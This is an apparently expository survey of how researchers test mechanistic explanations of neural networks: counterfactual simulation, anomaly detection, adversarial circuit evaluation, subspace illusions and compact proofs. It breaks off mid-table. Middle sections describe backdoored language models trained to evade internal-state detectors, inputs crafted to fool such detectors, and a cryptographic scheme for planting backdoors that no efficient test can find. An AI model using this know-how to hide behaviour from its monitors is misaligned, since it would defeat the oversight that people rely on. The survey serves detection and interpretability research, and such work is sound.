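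Li and colleagues tested their classifiers on unseen inputs from the same distribution as the training inputs, so they did not test whether the boundaries hold when the distribution shifts. There is reason to expect the boundary to move in entity binding. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that long filler text almost erases the positional signal for every early clause except the first, so a rule that also trusts the second and third clauses would probably fail on such prompts. Step 1 also means that the classifiers never see an input that the network gets wrong, and in use nobody knows beforehand which inputs those are.

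### Different high-level models for different inputs

Inputs that one explanation doesn't cover may still fit another simple explanation. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) divide the inputs into parts and describe the network with a different high-level model on each part.

They fine-tuned GPT-2 small to add three numbers from 1 to 10, which gives 1,000 possible inputs. Up to layer 4, the network holds the three numbers separately, and by layer 11 it holds only their total. No single hypothesis fits the layers in between well. The hypothesis that the network has already added the first two numbers is more accurate than the same hypothesis for either of the other two pairs, but it is still only partly accurate. One explanation is that the network has added the first two numbers for some inputs but not yet for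 others.

A trivial model that computes the whole sum in a single step always fits perfectly, but it does not explain how the network adds. Pîslar and colleagues therefore measure both the IIA of the combined explanation and its strength, which is the share of inputs not assigned to the trivial model. Moving difficult inputs to the trivial model can raise the IIA, but it lowers the strength.

To divide the inputs, the researchers choose a minimum IIA, such as 95%. For each high-level model, they rank the inputs by how well their swaps with other inputs succeed, then add inputs from the top until the next one would lower the group's IIA below the minimum. They assign the largest group to its model and repeat the procedure on the remaining inputs. They assign any inputs left at the end to the trivial model.

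In layer 7 of the addition network, combinations covered more inputs than any single model when the required IIA was between 90% and 100%. The gain was clearer on a second task, which has 64 inputs and requires GPT-2 small to evaluate short logical expressions with "and", "or" and "not". With a required IIA of 100%, single models covered at most half of the inputs. One combination covered 75%, and another covered 88% although each of its parts covered less than 50%. When the required IIA was 80%, every model covered all the inputs, so the combinations had no advantage.

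The 100% figures are stronger than most results in this field because the researchers tested every input and every swap within each group. However, the requirement does not apply to swaps between groups, and small groups prove little. In a group of one, the only possible swap is between an input and itself, which tests only the network's ordinary answer. The procedure also produces a list of inputs without a rule that describes them. A list is enough for a task with 64 inputs. For a task with too many inputs to test, researchers would still need a classifier like those of Li and colleagues to place a new input, and the result would depend on how well that classifier generalizes.

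### Checking a known variable on a new input

Researchers can test whether an explanation covers each new input as it arrives, instead of learning a boundary in advance. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) do this in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* to predict whether a model's answer to an unfamiliar prompt is right when the correct answer isn't available. They start from high-level models that earlier research had proposed and tested.

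In the name-completion task, their main method, counterfactual simulation, uses a high-level variable that represents whether the name to output is the first or the second one mentioned.

1. Run the model on the new prompt and see which value of the variable its answer implies. If it answers with the second name, the value is "second".
2. Copy the part of the internal state that carries the variable into runs on several prompts that the model is known to answer correctly.
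3. Count how often these runs now output the second name of their own prompt.

If the model processed the new prompt in the usual way, the state copied from it should have the predicted effect in any familiar prompt. The score is the share of familiar prompts where it does, so it amounts to an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) for a single source input. The method needs no examples of wrong answers.

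In the adder, suppose the familiar inputs all have digits from 0 to 4 and the new input is (7, 8, 6). Copying the value of unit A from the new input into a run on any familiar input gives the wrong sum, as in the earlier example, so the score is zero. The score correctly indicates that the explanation does not cover the new input. Bucketing could not have revealed this from small digits. But the network's answer, 21, is still correct, so a low score is direct evidence that the known mechanism is missing and only indirect evidence that the answer is wrong.

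The opposite mistake is also possible. An odd spelling may make the model compute the wrong value of the variable while the rest of the mechanism runs normally. The copied state will then reproduce that wrong value in every familiar prompt, so the score will be high even though the answer is wrong.

Value probing, which takes less compute, trains a classifier on familiar prompts to read the variable's value from the internal state. A new prompt's score is the highest probability the classifier assigns to any value. The score should drop when the internal state lies between two known values or far from all of them.

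Huang and colleagues tested both methods mainly on Llama 3 8B Instruct, with five tasks and two changes of prompt for each. They chose changes that leave the task the same but lower the model's accuracy. The baselines were the model's own confidence, measured by the probabilities of its output tokens, and probes trained on internal states without regard to their causal role. The measure was the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. These are seven of the ten comparisons, with the best baseline in each:

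| Task | Change to the prompt | Model's accuracy | Best baseline (AUC) | Counterfactual simulation (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price between two bounds | other currency symbol | 96% → 91% | 0.631 | 0.856 |
| Name completion | Chinese names | 98% → 83% | 0.767 | 0.997 |
| Country of a city | prompt in Japanese | 90% → 86% | 0.908 | 0.939 |
| Country of a city | both worked examples from Suriname | 90% → 72% | 0.858 | 0.931 |
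| Multiple-choice exam | extra option claiming that A is correct | 65% → 55% | 0.770 | 0.810 |
| Avoiding any mention of Harry Potter | longer passage | 97% → 96% | 0.931 | 0.860 |
| Avoiding any mention of Harry Potter | reworded question | 97% → 92% | 0.739 | 0.772 |

Counterfactual simulation was the best method in eight of the ten comparisons, and Huang and colleagues put its average gain over earlier methods at 13.84%. It did not have this lead on familiar prompts. On the price task, a probe on the prompt's last token reached an AUC of 0.955, compared with 0.907 for counterfactual simulation, but the probe fell to 0.627 with a new currency symbol. On the name-completion task, the same kind of probe fell from 0.822 to 0.444, worse than guessing, when the researchers reworded the prompt.

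They also varied how hard the city task was by drawing both worked examples from a single country. The model's accuracy was 89% with examples from Vietnam and 72% with examples from Suriname. Over that range, the AUC of the simplest confidence score fell from 0.903 to 0.693, while counterfactual simulation stayed at about 0.93.

Alignments with a higher IIA generally predicted correctness better, but some internal states in early layers had an IIA close to 1 and still predicted it poorly. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model computes these variables easily whether or not its final answer is correct. They recommend that, when two alignments have a similar IIA, researchers prefer the one that better predicts correctness.

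Counterfactual simulation depends on knowing a good high-level model. The exam covers subjects from abstract algebra to international law, and the only mechanism its questions share is the choice among options. On the exam's ordinary questions, the method reached 0.785, compared with 0.810 for the model's own confidence. It also takes a lot of compute, because each new prompt requires a separate run, with its full output, for every familiar prompt used. The researchers therefore did not run it on a 70-billion-parameter model.

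The shifts in these experiments are also mild in that they change only details that should not matter for the task, such as the currency symbol. Huang and colleagues chose them this way because they define a shift relative to the mechanism. A prompt built to make the model do something else entirely would be a different test. Even on these mild shifts, an AUC of 0.81 means that the method ranks the wrong answer above the right one in about one in five pairs.

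### Flagging unusual processing without an explanation

Mechanistic anomaly detection, a problem introduced by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, does not require a tested high-level model, which nobody has for most of what a large language model does. The task is to start from a trusted set of inputs on which the language model is known to behave normally, and to flag any new input whose output arises in a different way. The inputs from an interchange test could serve as the trusted set, and a flag would then warn that the test's result may not apply to that input.

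Researchers at the non-profit EleutherAI built a testbed of "quirky" language models. Each model answers as well as it can when the prompt contains the name Alice, and uses a consistent but unreliable rule of thumb when it contains Bob. A detector given only Alice prompts must then identify when the model is behaving as it does for Bob. EleutherAI's *mad research update* reported an average AUC of 0.95 with a simple technique.

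The detectors may have been reacting to the names, however. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, used 16 names of each kind and made the test deliberately unlike the trusted set. The trusted prompts contained easy questions and four Alice-like names, and the test prompts contained hard questions and 24 other names. With more names, detection became harder on almost every dataset. Most of the detectors measure how far the model's internal state lies from its typical values on the trusted set. The table gives the average AUC across detectors on four of the ten datasets:

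| Dataset | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring numbers | 0.962 | 0.971 |
| Adding numbers | 0.864 | 0.932 |
| Populations of cities | 0.909 | 0.494 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.488 | 0.528 |

Detection worked on arithmetic but was often no better than guessing on other tasks, even when the model had clearly learned both behaviours. No detector worked across all models and tasks. Changing the detector rarely helped, because those based on the model's internal state tended to succeed and fail on the same datasets. Johnston and colleagues conclude that such methods may be useful when little is at stake, but that high-stakes uses need better detectors and tests.

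An adversary can also fool detectors that look at internal states by crafting inputs that cause harmful behaviour while the internal state looks normal. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, look at the weights instead. They make many small random changes to the model's weights and record how much better or worse each changed version is at producing the model's original answer to a new input. They do the same for a set of trusted inputs. If the model handles two inputs by the same mechanism, the same changes should help or harm both, so their records should correlate. The method flags a new input when its record correlates only weakly with those of the trusted set.

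In the adder, a small change to the weight on unit B alters the answer to (7, 8, 6) but has no effect on the answer to any input with small digits, where B is zero. Keenan and colleagues make a similar argument for hidden behaviours in general. Changing the weights in some directions affects performance on ordinary inputs, while changing them in others has almost no effect. A hidden mechanism that leaves ordinary performance intact must lie mostly in the second group of directions, so the weight changes that affect the mechanism largely don't affect performance on ordinary inputs.

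The main tests used backdoors, behaviours that an attacker trains into a model and that appear only when the input contains a trigger. The tests on image classifiers scored defences on both stopping attacks and keeping accuracy on clean images. The method averaged 0.93 across seven attacks and four datasets, against 0.83 for the next best. On language models, the AUC was at least 0.98 across several kinds of backdoor, including in models trained to evade detectors that read internal states.

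These results are much better than those on quirky models, but they come from a different testbed, so they do not show that the new method would succeed where the older ones failed. Keenan and colleagues describe their evidence on adversarial and unfamiliar images as preliminary. They use backdoors because models that reason deceptively on their own are hard to obtain. Their theoretical argument also applies best to mechanisms separate from the ordinary ones. If a model misbehaved by using its normal reasoning for a bad end, it might respond to weight changes much as it does on trusted inputs.

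An AUC of 0.98 can be too low when failures are rare. Suppose the scores of normal and anomalous inputs follow bell curves of equal width. A threshold that flags 1% of normal inputs then catches about 72% of anomalous ones. If one input in 10,000 is anomalous, a million inputs contain 100 anomalies, and the detector flags about 72 of them and raises roughly 10,000 false alarms. Many of those false alarms would probably come from harmless inputs that differ from the trusted set.

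## Searches for inputs and interventions that break an explanation

A detector that checks inputs as they arrive can flag a failure only after someone submits the input that causes it. Researchers can look for failures beforehand by searching for the inputs or interventions on which an explanation does worst. A directed search may find a failure that random sampling would almost never hit. A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret, because its value as evidence depends on how thorough it was.

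### The worst of a million pairs

In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024), uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso searched for the inputs on which three published circuits in small models perform worst. The first is the name-completion circuit in GPT-2 small. The second, in the same model, completes prompts such as "The dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16", where any two-digit number above 94 makes sense. The third, in a four-layer model, completes the documentation of a Python function with the name of the next parameter not yet described.

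For each circuit, they tested all one million pairings of 1,000 clean inputs with 1,000 corrupted inputs. In each test, the circuit runs on the clean input, while resample ablation gives every connection outside the circuit the value it takes on the corrupted input. They then measured the KL divergence of the circuit's output from the full model's output on the clean input, which is zero when the two probability distributions match. If the full model is almost certain of one word, the divergence is roughly −ln of the probability that the circuit gives that word, so a divergence of 5 means the circuit gives it a probability of about 1 in 150.

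| Circuit | Mean, all combinations | Largest, all combinations | Mean, matched inputs | Largest, matched inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name completion | 5.15 | 14.64 | 0.59 | 8.83 |
| Python documentation | 3.91 | 12.07 | 1.38 | 9.97 |
| Later year | 2.09 | 5.31 | 0.08 | 0.60 |

The last two columns come from a second run with a million matched pairs. Researchers first found and tested these circuits on clean and corrupted inputs that were much more alike than freely mixed ones, sharing the same place and object for name completion and the same event and century for the year task. Mixing all inputs freely is a much harsher test and raises the mean divergence for name completion almost ninefold.

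uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso defend the harsher test by pointing out that nothing in the published algorithm depends on the place or the object, so taking those from another prompt should do no harm. This is a fair test of the algorithm as stated, but it goes beyond what the circuit's discoverers tested. The matched run is closer to their claim, and it also contains bad failures. Its largest divergence for name completion is more than 15 standard deviations above the mean. In one matched pair, Stephen and Jacob are at a house and Jacob gives someone a necklace. The full model answers "Stephen", but the circuit answers "Jacob", the name it should suppress.

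Of the ten worst freely mixed pairs for name completion, six involve a kiss or a necklace and four involve a basketball. The prompts contain only eight different objects. When the researchers grouped all the pairs by object, those with "kiss" or "necklace" did especially badly, although some other objects and object-place combinations also did poorly. The researchers suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit are inactive in ordinary contexts and become active when the object is romantic, but they have not yet traced such a mechanism.

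In eight of these ten pairs, the circuit's top prediction is "them", which probably comes from the corrupted input. In a typical corrupted input, Samuel and Adam go to the garden and Daniel gives a drink to someone, so "them" is a natural ending. The documentation circuit fails in a similar way. Seven of its ten worst pairs use the same corrupted input, a function with a parameter called "file", and in all seven the circuit's top prediction is "file", which doesn't occur in the clean input. Signals from outside the circuit can therefore override it in both tasks.

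The divergence sizes in the freely mixed run need some caution, because they don't always fit the outputs listed beside them. In two of the ten worst name-completion pairs, the circuit's first choice is the right name. A divergence above 13 would mean that the circuit gives this name a probability below 1 in 400,000, but the first choice from a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens must have a probability of at least about 1 in 50,000. The listed examples from the matched run fit their scores much better.

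The year circuit has no comparable failure, as its first choice matches the full model's in all ten of its worst pairs. These pairs have a late year such as 1694 in the clean input and an early one such as 1601 in the corrupted input. Only five endings are possible after 94, but 98 are possible after 01, so any influence from the corrupted input spreads the circuit's probability over many wrong endings. This explains which pairs score worst, but probably not why the divergence reaches 5.31. If the model spread its probability evenly over the possible endings, the divergence between its outputs on the two prompts would be only ln(98/5), or about 3.

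### Bounding a high percentile

The largest divergence in a sample is only a lower bound on the worst case, since another million pairs might contain a larger one. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso therefore also show how to bound a high percentile of the divergence.

The method draws independent pairs, sorts their scores, and uses the score slightly above the desired percentile as the bound. To bound the 95th percentile with a margin of one point, it takes the score 96% of the way up the list. With 1,282 pairs, this is the 1,231st smallest score. On average, 1,218 of the scores fall below the true 95th percentile, with a standard deviation of about 8. The bound is too low only if at least 1,231 of them do, which happens with probability 5%.

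| Percentile to bound | Margin | Confidence | Independent pairs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95th | 4 points | 95% | 59 |
| 95th | 1 point | 95% | 1,282 |
| 99th | 0.5 points | 95% | 1,049 |
| 99.9th | 0.05 points | 99.9% | 31,236 |

With 59 pairs, the method simply takes the largest score, and the calculation is the same as for the zero-failure bound.

The million freely mixed pairs are not independent, so the researchers suggest counting them as 1,000 samples. This gives about 92% confidence for the 95th percentile and 93% for the 99th. For name completion, the upper bound on the 95th percentile then lies between 7.99 and 9.25, which are the sample's 95th and 99th percentiles.

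A bound on the 95th percentile does not limit the scores of the worst 5% of pairs, and it covers only prompts from the same template with the same eight objects. The researchers expect the circuits to do even worse on slightly shifted inputs, but they did not test this. They also drew pairs at random and then examined the worst ones, rather than searching specifically for failures. They propose that methods for finding circuits take worst-case scores into account.

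### Choosing the ablation to do the most damage

A circuit test usually ablates everything outside the circuit at once, which can hide components that cancel each other. Suppose one component raises the answer by 3 and another lowers it by 3. Ablating both leaves the answer unchanged, so both look unimportant in the test, but ablating either one alone changes the answer by 3.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) sets the stricter requirement that removing any combination of the parts marked unimportant, fully or partly, should leave the output unchanged. The paper applies this to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Its method writes each of 24 weight matrices as a sum of many very simple matrices, called subcomponents. About 10,000 subcomponents were in use after training.

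A second neural network predicts how important each subcomponent is at each token of an input, on a scale from 0 to 1. At a typical token, only 205 subcomponents have an importance above zero. During a test, each subcomponent keeps this share of its normal strength:

share kept = g + (1 − g) × r

where g is its importance and r is any number between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with g = 1 always stays at full strength. If g = 0, the test may remove it, keep it, or do anything in between.

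No one can try every combination of r for thousands of subcomponents, so the training uses both random values of r and values that an adversary adjusts by gradient ascent to push the output as far as possible from the original model's. When the researchers trained without the adversary, a later attack could make the output worse than a random guess.

The requirement also rules out explanations that merely memorize. For each training input, someone could invent a component that gives the right output on that input and mark it as important only there. Removing all the unimportant components would then leave the right output on every training input, though the components would only be a list of answers. This explanation fails once the test keeps some of the unimportant components, because they interfere with the important one.

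With random values of r, the decomposed model's prediction loss on new text was 2.84, compared with 2.71 for the original. The original model had reached 2.84 after about 27% of its training compute. The adversary does much more damage if it has enough steps:

| Steps of adversarial search | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.26 |
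| 320 | 40.22 |

After 320 steps, the adversary can change the output completely while altering only what the method classifies as unimportant, although the first row alone would make the decomposition look fairly robust. The true worst case may be even higher, since gradient ascent can miss it.

Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness is too strict a requirement. A network may contain many circuits that are unused on a given input, each of which adds a little noise. Suppose 1,000 unused circuits each add +0.01 or −0.01 at random. Their total is usually about 0.3 in either direction, but an adversary that removes only the negative ones leaves a total of about 5. The explanation would fail this test even though it correctly identifies those circuits as unused.

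They make the adversary use the same values of r for every input in a batch so that it can't exploit such noise. An attack then succeeds only if it damages many inputs at once, which is more likely to indicate a systematic flaw. The score is averaged over evaluation batches of 128 sequences of 512 tokens, so the method looks for the worst intervention but averages over inputs. Felekis and colleagues instead look for the worst environment and average over interventions. An explanation can pass either test and still fail when a rare input and a rare intervention occur together.

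The inputs also come from ordinary text, as in training. The procedure doesn't test whether the second network still predicts importance correctly on shifted inputs, so an attacker could search for an input where that network assigns zero importance to a vital subcomponent. The discussion of formal verification below covers attacks of this kind on replacement networks.

Bushnaq and colleagues have no precise answer to how much robustness is enough, but suggest that it should depend on which ablations people want to perform. For example, someone who removes a model's knowledge of biology needs the rest of the model to keep working. It matters less if the model fails under an ablation that people would use only to break it.

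### Internal states that no input produces

Even an intervention that breaks an explanation may reveal little about how the network normally works, because it can put the network in an internal state that no input produces. In the three-digit adder, about a fifth of all swaps put it in such a state.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, show why interventions so often produce states that don't occur naturally. Suppose the natural states for one kind of input fill a disc of radius 1. Replacing the second coordinate of (1, 0) with that of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and therefore outside the disc, although both original points are on its edge. The only shapes that avoid this problem are boxes whose sides line up with the coordinates. Grant and colleagues also found that each of three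 common methods, including the Boundless DAS used on Alpaca, produced states that differed from natural ones by more than natural states differ among themselves.

Some of these unnatural states are harmless. The rest of the network may ignore the part of the state that changed, or it may use only a variable's sign, so that values of 1 and 3 have the same effect. If that variable is normally 3 when another variable is large, a swap might set it to 1 while the other stays large. No input causes that combination, but it has the same effect on the rest of the network as the natural one.

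Other unnatural states activate pathways that the network does not normally use. Grant and colleagues give an example with three hidden units, in which the network answers "A" if the units' total is above zero and "B" otherwise. Each class has two kinds of input. A common intervention adds the average difference between the A states and the B states to a B state, to see whether the answer changes to "A":

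| Internal state | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first kind | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| A, second kind | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| B, either kind | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| B, first kind, plus the difference | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| B, second kind, plus the difference | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

The intervention works on both kinds of B input, but on the first kind it works only through unit 3, which is inactive on every natural input. Moving the altered state to the nearest mixture of natural A states makes unit 3 inactive again, and the answer no longer changes to "A". The intervention's success therefore does not show how the network recognizes an A.

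The same side effect can stay hidden until the context changes. In an extended version of the example, unit 3 also raises the score of a third answer, C, whose score also depends on a value supplied by the context. After the intervention on the first kind of B input, the network answers "A" when the context value is below 0.75 and "C" when it is above. Without the intervention, it would not answer "C" when the value is below 1. A test that used only contexts with low values would miss the problem, and Grant and colleagues note that nobody can test every context.

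As a remedy, they added a penalty when training the alignment that pulls each swapped state towards the average of natural states with the same high-level variable values. On Alpaca's price task, a small penalty brought the swapped states closer to natural ones without lowering the IIA. They also tested a version that applies the penalty only to the directions that carry the variables, using artificial data with ten classes. In that test, an alignment trained on one group of classes transferred better to another group than one trained with ordinary DAS.

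The penalty treats harmless and harmful states alike, and the evidence that it improves transfer comes from simple artificial data. Grant and colleagues say they have no reliable way to tell which unnatural states are harmful. They also point out that whether a state is harmful depends on the claim. If the claim is about how a network handles ordinary inputs, a failure in a state that no input produces is weak evidence against it. But if the explanation is meant to guide an edit, the failure matters, because the edited network may enter such states every time it runs.

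The three circuits above failed under resample ablation, which mixes signals from two prompts. Mixing signals freely makes them less compatible, which limits what the failures show. When the name-completion circuit outputs "them", the test shows that arbitrary signals from the rest of the model can break the circuit, but not that the circuit is inactive when the whole model runs on a single prompt about a kiss.

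### The dispute over subspace illusions

Unnatural states can also make a wrong explanation pass a test. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes how swapping activations along a learned direction can control a network's output through a route the network does not normally use. The paper calls this an interpretability illusion.

One example is a network that copies a number x. Its three hidden units have the values (x, 0, x), and its output is unit 3 plus twice unit 2. Unit 1 has no effect on the output. Unit 2 could affect the output but is always zero, so the output comes entirely from unit 3.

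Now suppose a researcher swaps along the direction that combines units 1 and 2 equally, with x = 1 in the base and x = 5 in the source. Unit 1 differs by 4 between the two inputs, and the swap adds half of this difference to each of units 1 and 2. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the researcher had swapped x. The swap succeeds for every pair of inputs without changing unit 3.

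Makelov and colleagues propose a check for real networks. It removes the part of the direction that does not affect later computation and repeats the swap with the rest. If the swap's effect mostly disappears, the direction was probably relying on a route that is normally inactive. They tried this on GPT-2 small with two directions that should each carry the order of the two names in the name-completion task. One came from the multilayer perceptron (MLP) of layer 8, a block that processes each token separately and that earlier work had found contributes almost nothing to the task. The other came from the residual stream, the running internal state that each layer reads and adds to.

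| What the swap replaces | Shift in preference between names | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP block | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction found in the MLP block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction without the ignored part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction without the ignored part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

On average, a shift of 100% removes the model's preference for the right name, and a larger shift makes it favour the wrong name. The residual-stream direction keeps most of its effect in the check, while the MLP direction loses most of its effect. The MLP direction is also suspicious because it has a larger effect than the whole MLP block. Makelov and colleagues expect such directions to be common in MLP blocks between two communicating parts of a network. They regard the residual-stream result as a success and do not reject swaps along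 directions in general.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom developed DAS, object to the word "illusion". They see no reason to expect natural variation in a network's internal state to avoid directions that don't affect later layers, so they regard these findings as ordinary facts about how networks represent information.

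Wu and colleagues also argue that the check rejects good directions. In the copying network, unit 3 is clearly a good place to swap. When they remove the part of that direction that the output ignores and repeat the swap from 1 to 5, the output is 1.8, a loss of 80% of the effect. However, their vector has length less than 1, and Makelov and colleagues define a swap with a vector of length exactly 1. Rescaling the vector to length 1 removes the loss, although Wu and colleagues say the loss would grow. The hidden values become (1, 1.6, 1.8), and the output is 2 × 1.6 + 1.8 = 5.

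Even so, the check fails in the copying network, because the misleading direction passes it too. The network's output is a single number that depends on only one direction in the hidden layer. The check removes the part of a candidate direction that doesn't affect the output, so every direction that affects the output at all leaves the same remainder. Makelov and colleagues say that the distinction between good and misleading directions is artificial in this network, since rotating the coordinates swaps them. The GPT-2 results are better evidence for the check, because it did separate the two directions there.

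Wu and colleagues' objection to the GPT-2 experiment is stronger. The MLP direction flips only 4.2% of answers in a model that gets 91.6% of the prompts right, and they would call this a failure to find any structure. The shift in preference can also be large when nothing important changes. If a swap lowers the probability of the right name from 50.5% to 50.25%, the shift is about 50%. Makelov and colleagues anticipated this objection, arguing that several components often contribute to one signal, so three components with a shift of 50% each would reliably change the answer. The model's average preference for the right name in this task is about 33 to 1, and removing 46.7% of it on the logarithmic scale leaves roughly 6 to 1. This is a real change, but anyone who judged the direction by IIA would have rejected it.

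Makelov and colleagues also found directions of this kind in a larger model's recall of facts, fitting each one to a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues reply that a direction fitted to one pair only has to return the answer from the source, and would probably not work on other facts. They recommend fitting a direction on many examples and testing it on separate ones, as researchers do with other learned models.

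Held-out test examples may not reveal the problem if they come from the same distribution, as with the wrong explanation that passed on equal inputs. If unit 1 of the copying network copied a second input that always equals x in the test distribution, the misleading swap would fail when the two inputs differed, while a swap of unit 3 would still work. Testing on inputs that break such correlations would distinguish the two directions, but it would not settle whether "illusion" is the right word.

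The two groups agree on most of the measurements. Wu and colleagues repeated the name-order experiment and obtained an IIA of 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP block, close to the earlier figures.

### Backdoors that no efficient search finds

All these searches rely on a failure leaving some sign they can follow. An adversary who trains the model can remove that sign. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves this in two settings, under standard cryptographic assumptions.

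If the tester can only submit inputs and read the outputs, a malicious trainer can add a backdoor to any model by using a digital signature scheme. In such a scheme, anyone can check whether the code attached to a message is valid, but only the holder of a secret key can feasibly produce a valid code. The altered model behaves like the original unless the input carries a valid signature, which lets the trainer control the answer. To see any difference, the tester would have to forge a signature. Trying more inputs does not help, and neither does searching step by step for more suspicious ones, because an almost valid signature has no more effect than a random one.

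A tester who can inspect the inside of such a model might notice the part that checks signatures. The other result covers testers with complete access, including the architecture, weights and training data. It applies to certain algorithms that transform the input with random features and then learn from the transformed input. The malicious trainer runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the algorithm's random numbers. No efficient test can then distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one.

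This result applies to interchange tests because they are efficient. If the backdoored model had a noticeably lower IIA than an honest one, measuring IIA would detect the backdoor, which the theorem rules out. The same is true of a gradient search over ablations. An explanation of the honest model would therefore pass equally well on the backdoored one, but would give the wrong prediction whenever the trainer used the backdoor.

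The proofs require a trainer who deliberately plants the backdoor, a tester with limited computing power, and cryptographic problems that are as hard as researchers believe. The result for testers with full access covers a specific family of learning algorithms. It does not show that anyone can hide a backdoor as thoroughly in a large language model, or suggest that ordinary training produces such backdoors by accident. But if the trainer is not trustworthy, a failed search for bad inputs cannot rule out a backdoor.

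## Proofs of model performance built from mechanistic explanations

A search that finds no bad inputs may still have missed some. A proof that covers every input in the stated domain would remove that doubt. The simplest such proof runs the network on every input, which is infeasible for a language model. A compact proof uses an explanation of the network to bound its performance with far less checking.

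The three-digit adder outputs the sum of unit A, unit B and a third unit. Someone who knows that A and B together carry x + y can check this on the 100 combinations of x and y, then check that the third unit carries z for each of the 10 values of z. These 110 checks prove that all 1,000 answers are right.

The wrong explanation, in which unit A alone carries x + y, leaves unit B unexplained. A proof must assume the worst case for any unexplained part, which here means that B might take any value from 0 to 9 on any input. No answer is then certain, so the certified accuracy is 0%. On digits from 0 to 4, unit B is always zero, and the same explanation gives a certified accuracy of 100%. The accuracy a proof can certify therefore depends on the chosen domain as much as the result of an interchange test does.

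### A transformer that finds the largest number

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this approach in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, using small transformers with one layer, one attention head and no MLP block. Each model takes four numbers from 0 to 63 as input and outputs the largest. There are 64^4 = 16,777,216 possible sequences, and each model was trained on 384,000 random ones, less than 2.5% of the total. The researchers trained 151 models from different random seeds, and the models' accuracy over all sequences averaged 99.92%.

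The attention head scores each number in the sequence, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and combines information from the numbers in proportion to those weights. In these models, the score rises by about 1.24 whenever the number increases by 1. Weights grow exponentially with scores, so the head gives 55 about 3.4 times as much weight as 54. The head then copies what it attends to, so each number raises its own output score more than any other number's.

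Copying is unreliable for numbers from 0 to about 6, but this matters only when all four numbers are that small, which happens in roughly one sequence in 7,000. The answer hardly depends on the order of the numbers or on the direct path, a connection through which the last number influences the output without passing through the head.

### From the weights to a certified accuracy

A compact proof in this style has two parts. The first is a program that takes a model's weights and returns a number. The second is a mathematical argument, written once for a given architecture, that this number never exceeds the model's true accuracy. Running the program on a trained model gives a certified lower bound on its accuracy.

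The explanation determines what the program checks and where it assumes the worst case. A wrong explanation can therefore make the bound low but cannot make it false. Gross and colleagues approximate the length of a proof by the number of arithmetic operations the program performs.

The brute-force program runs the model on every sequence and counts the correct answers. It gives the exact accuracy and takes an estimated 2^47 operations, or about 140 trillion.

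A much shorter proof is called cubic because its cost grows with the cube of the number of possible tokens, here 64. It works as follows:

1. For each wrong answer, take the model's output score for that answer minus its score for the true maximum. The model is right if all these differences are negative.
2. Split each difference into contributions from the direct path, from the positions and from the numbers that the head attends to. The direct path depends only on the last number, so the program computes its contribution exactly.
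3. For the positions, assume that the head pays all its attention to the worst one.
4. For the numbers, replace each sequence with "pure" sequences, which contain at most three different numbers: the maximum, the last number and one other.
5. Check the pure sequences in their worst order, and count an original sequence as correct only if all the pure sequences that replace it pass.

The fourth step saves the most work. Take the sequence (12, 40, 55, 30). Leaving position aside, the head's contribution to the difference for some wrong answer is a weighted average over the four numbers:

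(N + p·a + q·b) / (D + p + q)

Here p and q are the attention weights of 12 and 40 before the model scales the weights to add up to 1. The values a and b are the differences that 12 and 40 would produce alone. N and D are the corresponding totals for 55 and 30.

If 12 filled both of the first two places, the contribution would be (N + 2pa) / (D + 2p). If 40 filled both, it would be (N + 2qb) / (D + 2q). The two numerators add up to twice the original numerator, and the two denominators to twice the original denominator, so the original fraction must lie between the other two. A model that is right on (12, 12, 55, 30) and (40, 40, 55, 30) must therefore be right on (12, 40, 55, 30).

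Gross and colleagues note that a cruder argument, which let the attention weights take any values, would certify an accuracy of 0%, because a head that gives no weight to the largest number cannot find it. Using pure sequences keeps the weights tied to the head's actual behavior.

The cubic proof checks at most 64^3 combinations of maximum, last number and third number. It computes the matrices for each part of the model only once and reuses them. It takes about 2^25 (34 million) operations, four million times fewer than brute force. The certified accuracy averages 95.31%.

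A still shorter proof cannot check every combination of three numbers, so it has to use more of the explanation. The attention score depends almost entirely on a number's size, so the program can group all numbers well below the maximum and assume the worst copying behaviour found among them. It can also assume the worst effect of the direct path over all possible last numbers.

These shortcuts lose accuracy because they combine worst cases that cannot occur together. Suppose one quantity is 0 in case 1 and 10 in case 2, while another is 10 in case 1 and 0 in case 2. Their sum is always 10, but their separate minimums add up to 0. Gross and colleagues recover much of the loss by moving the second quantity's average for each case into the first quantity before taking the minimums, which gives the correct bound of 10 in this example.

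| Proof | Estimated operations | Average certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2^47 | 99.92% |
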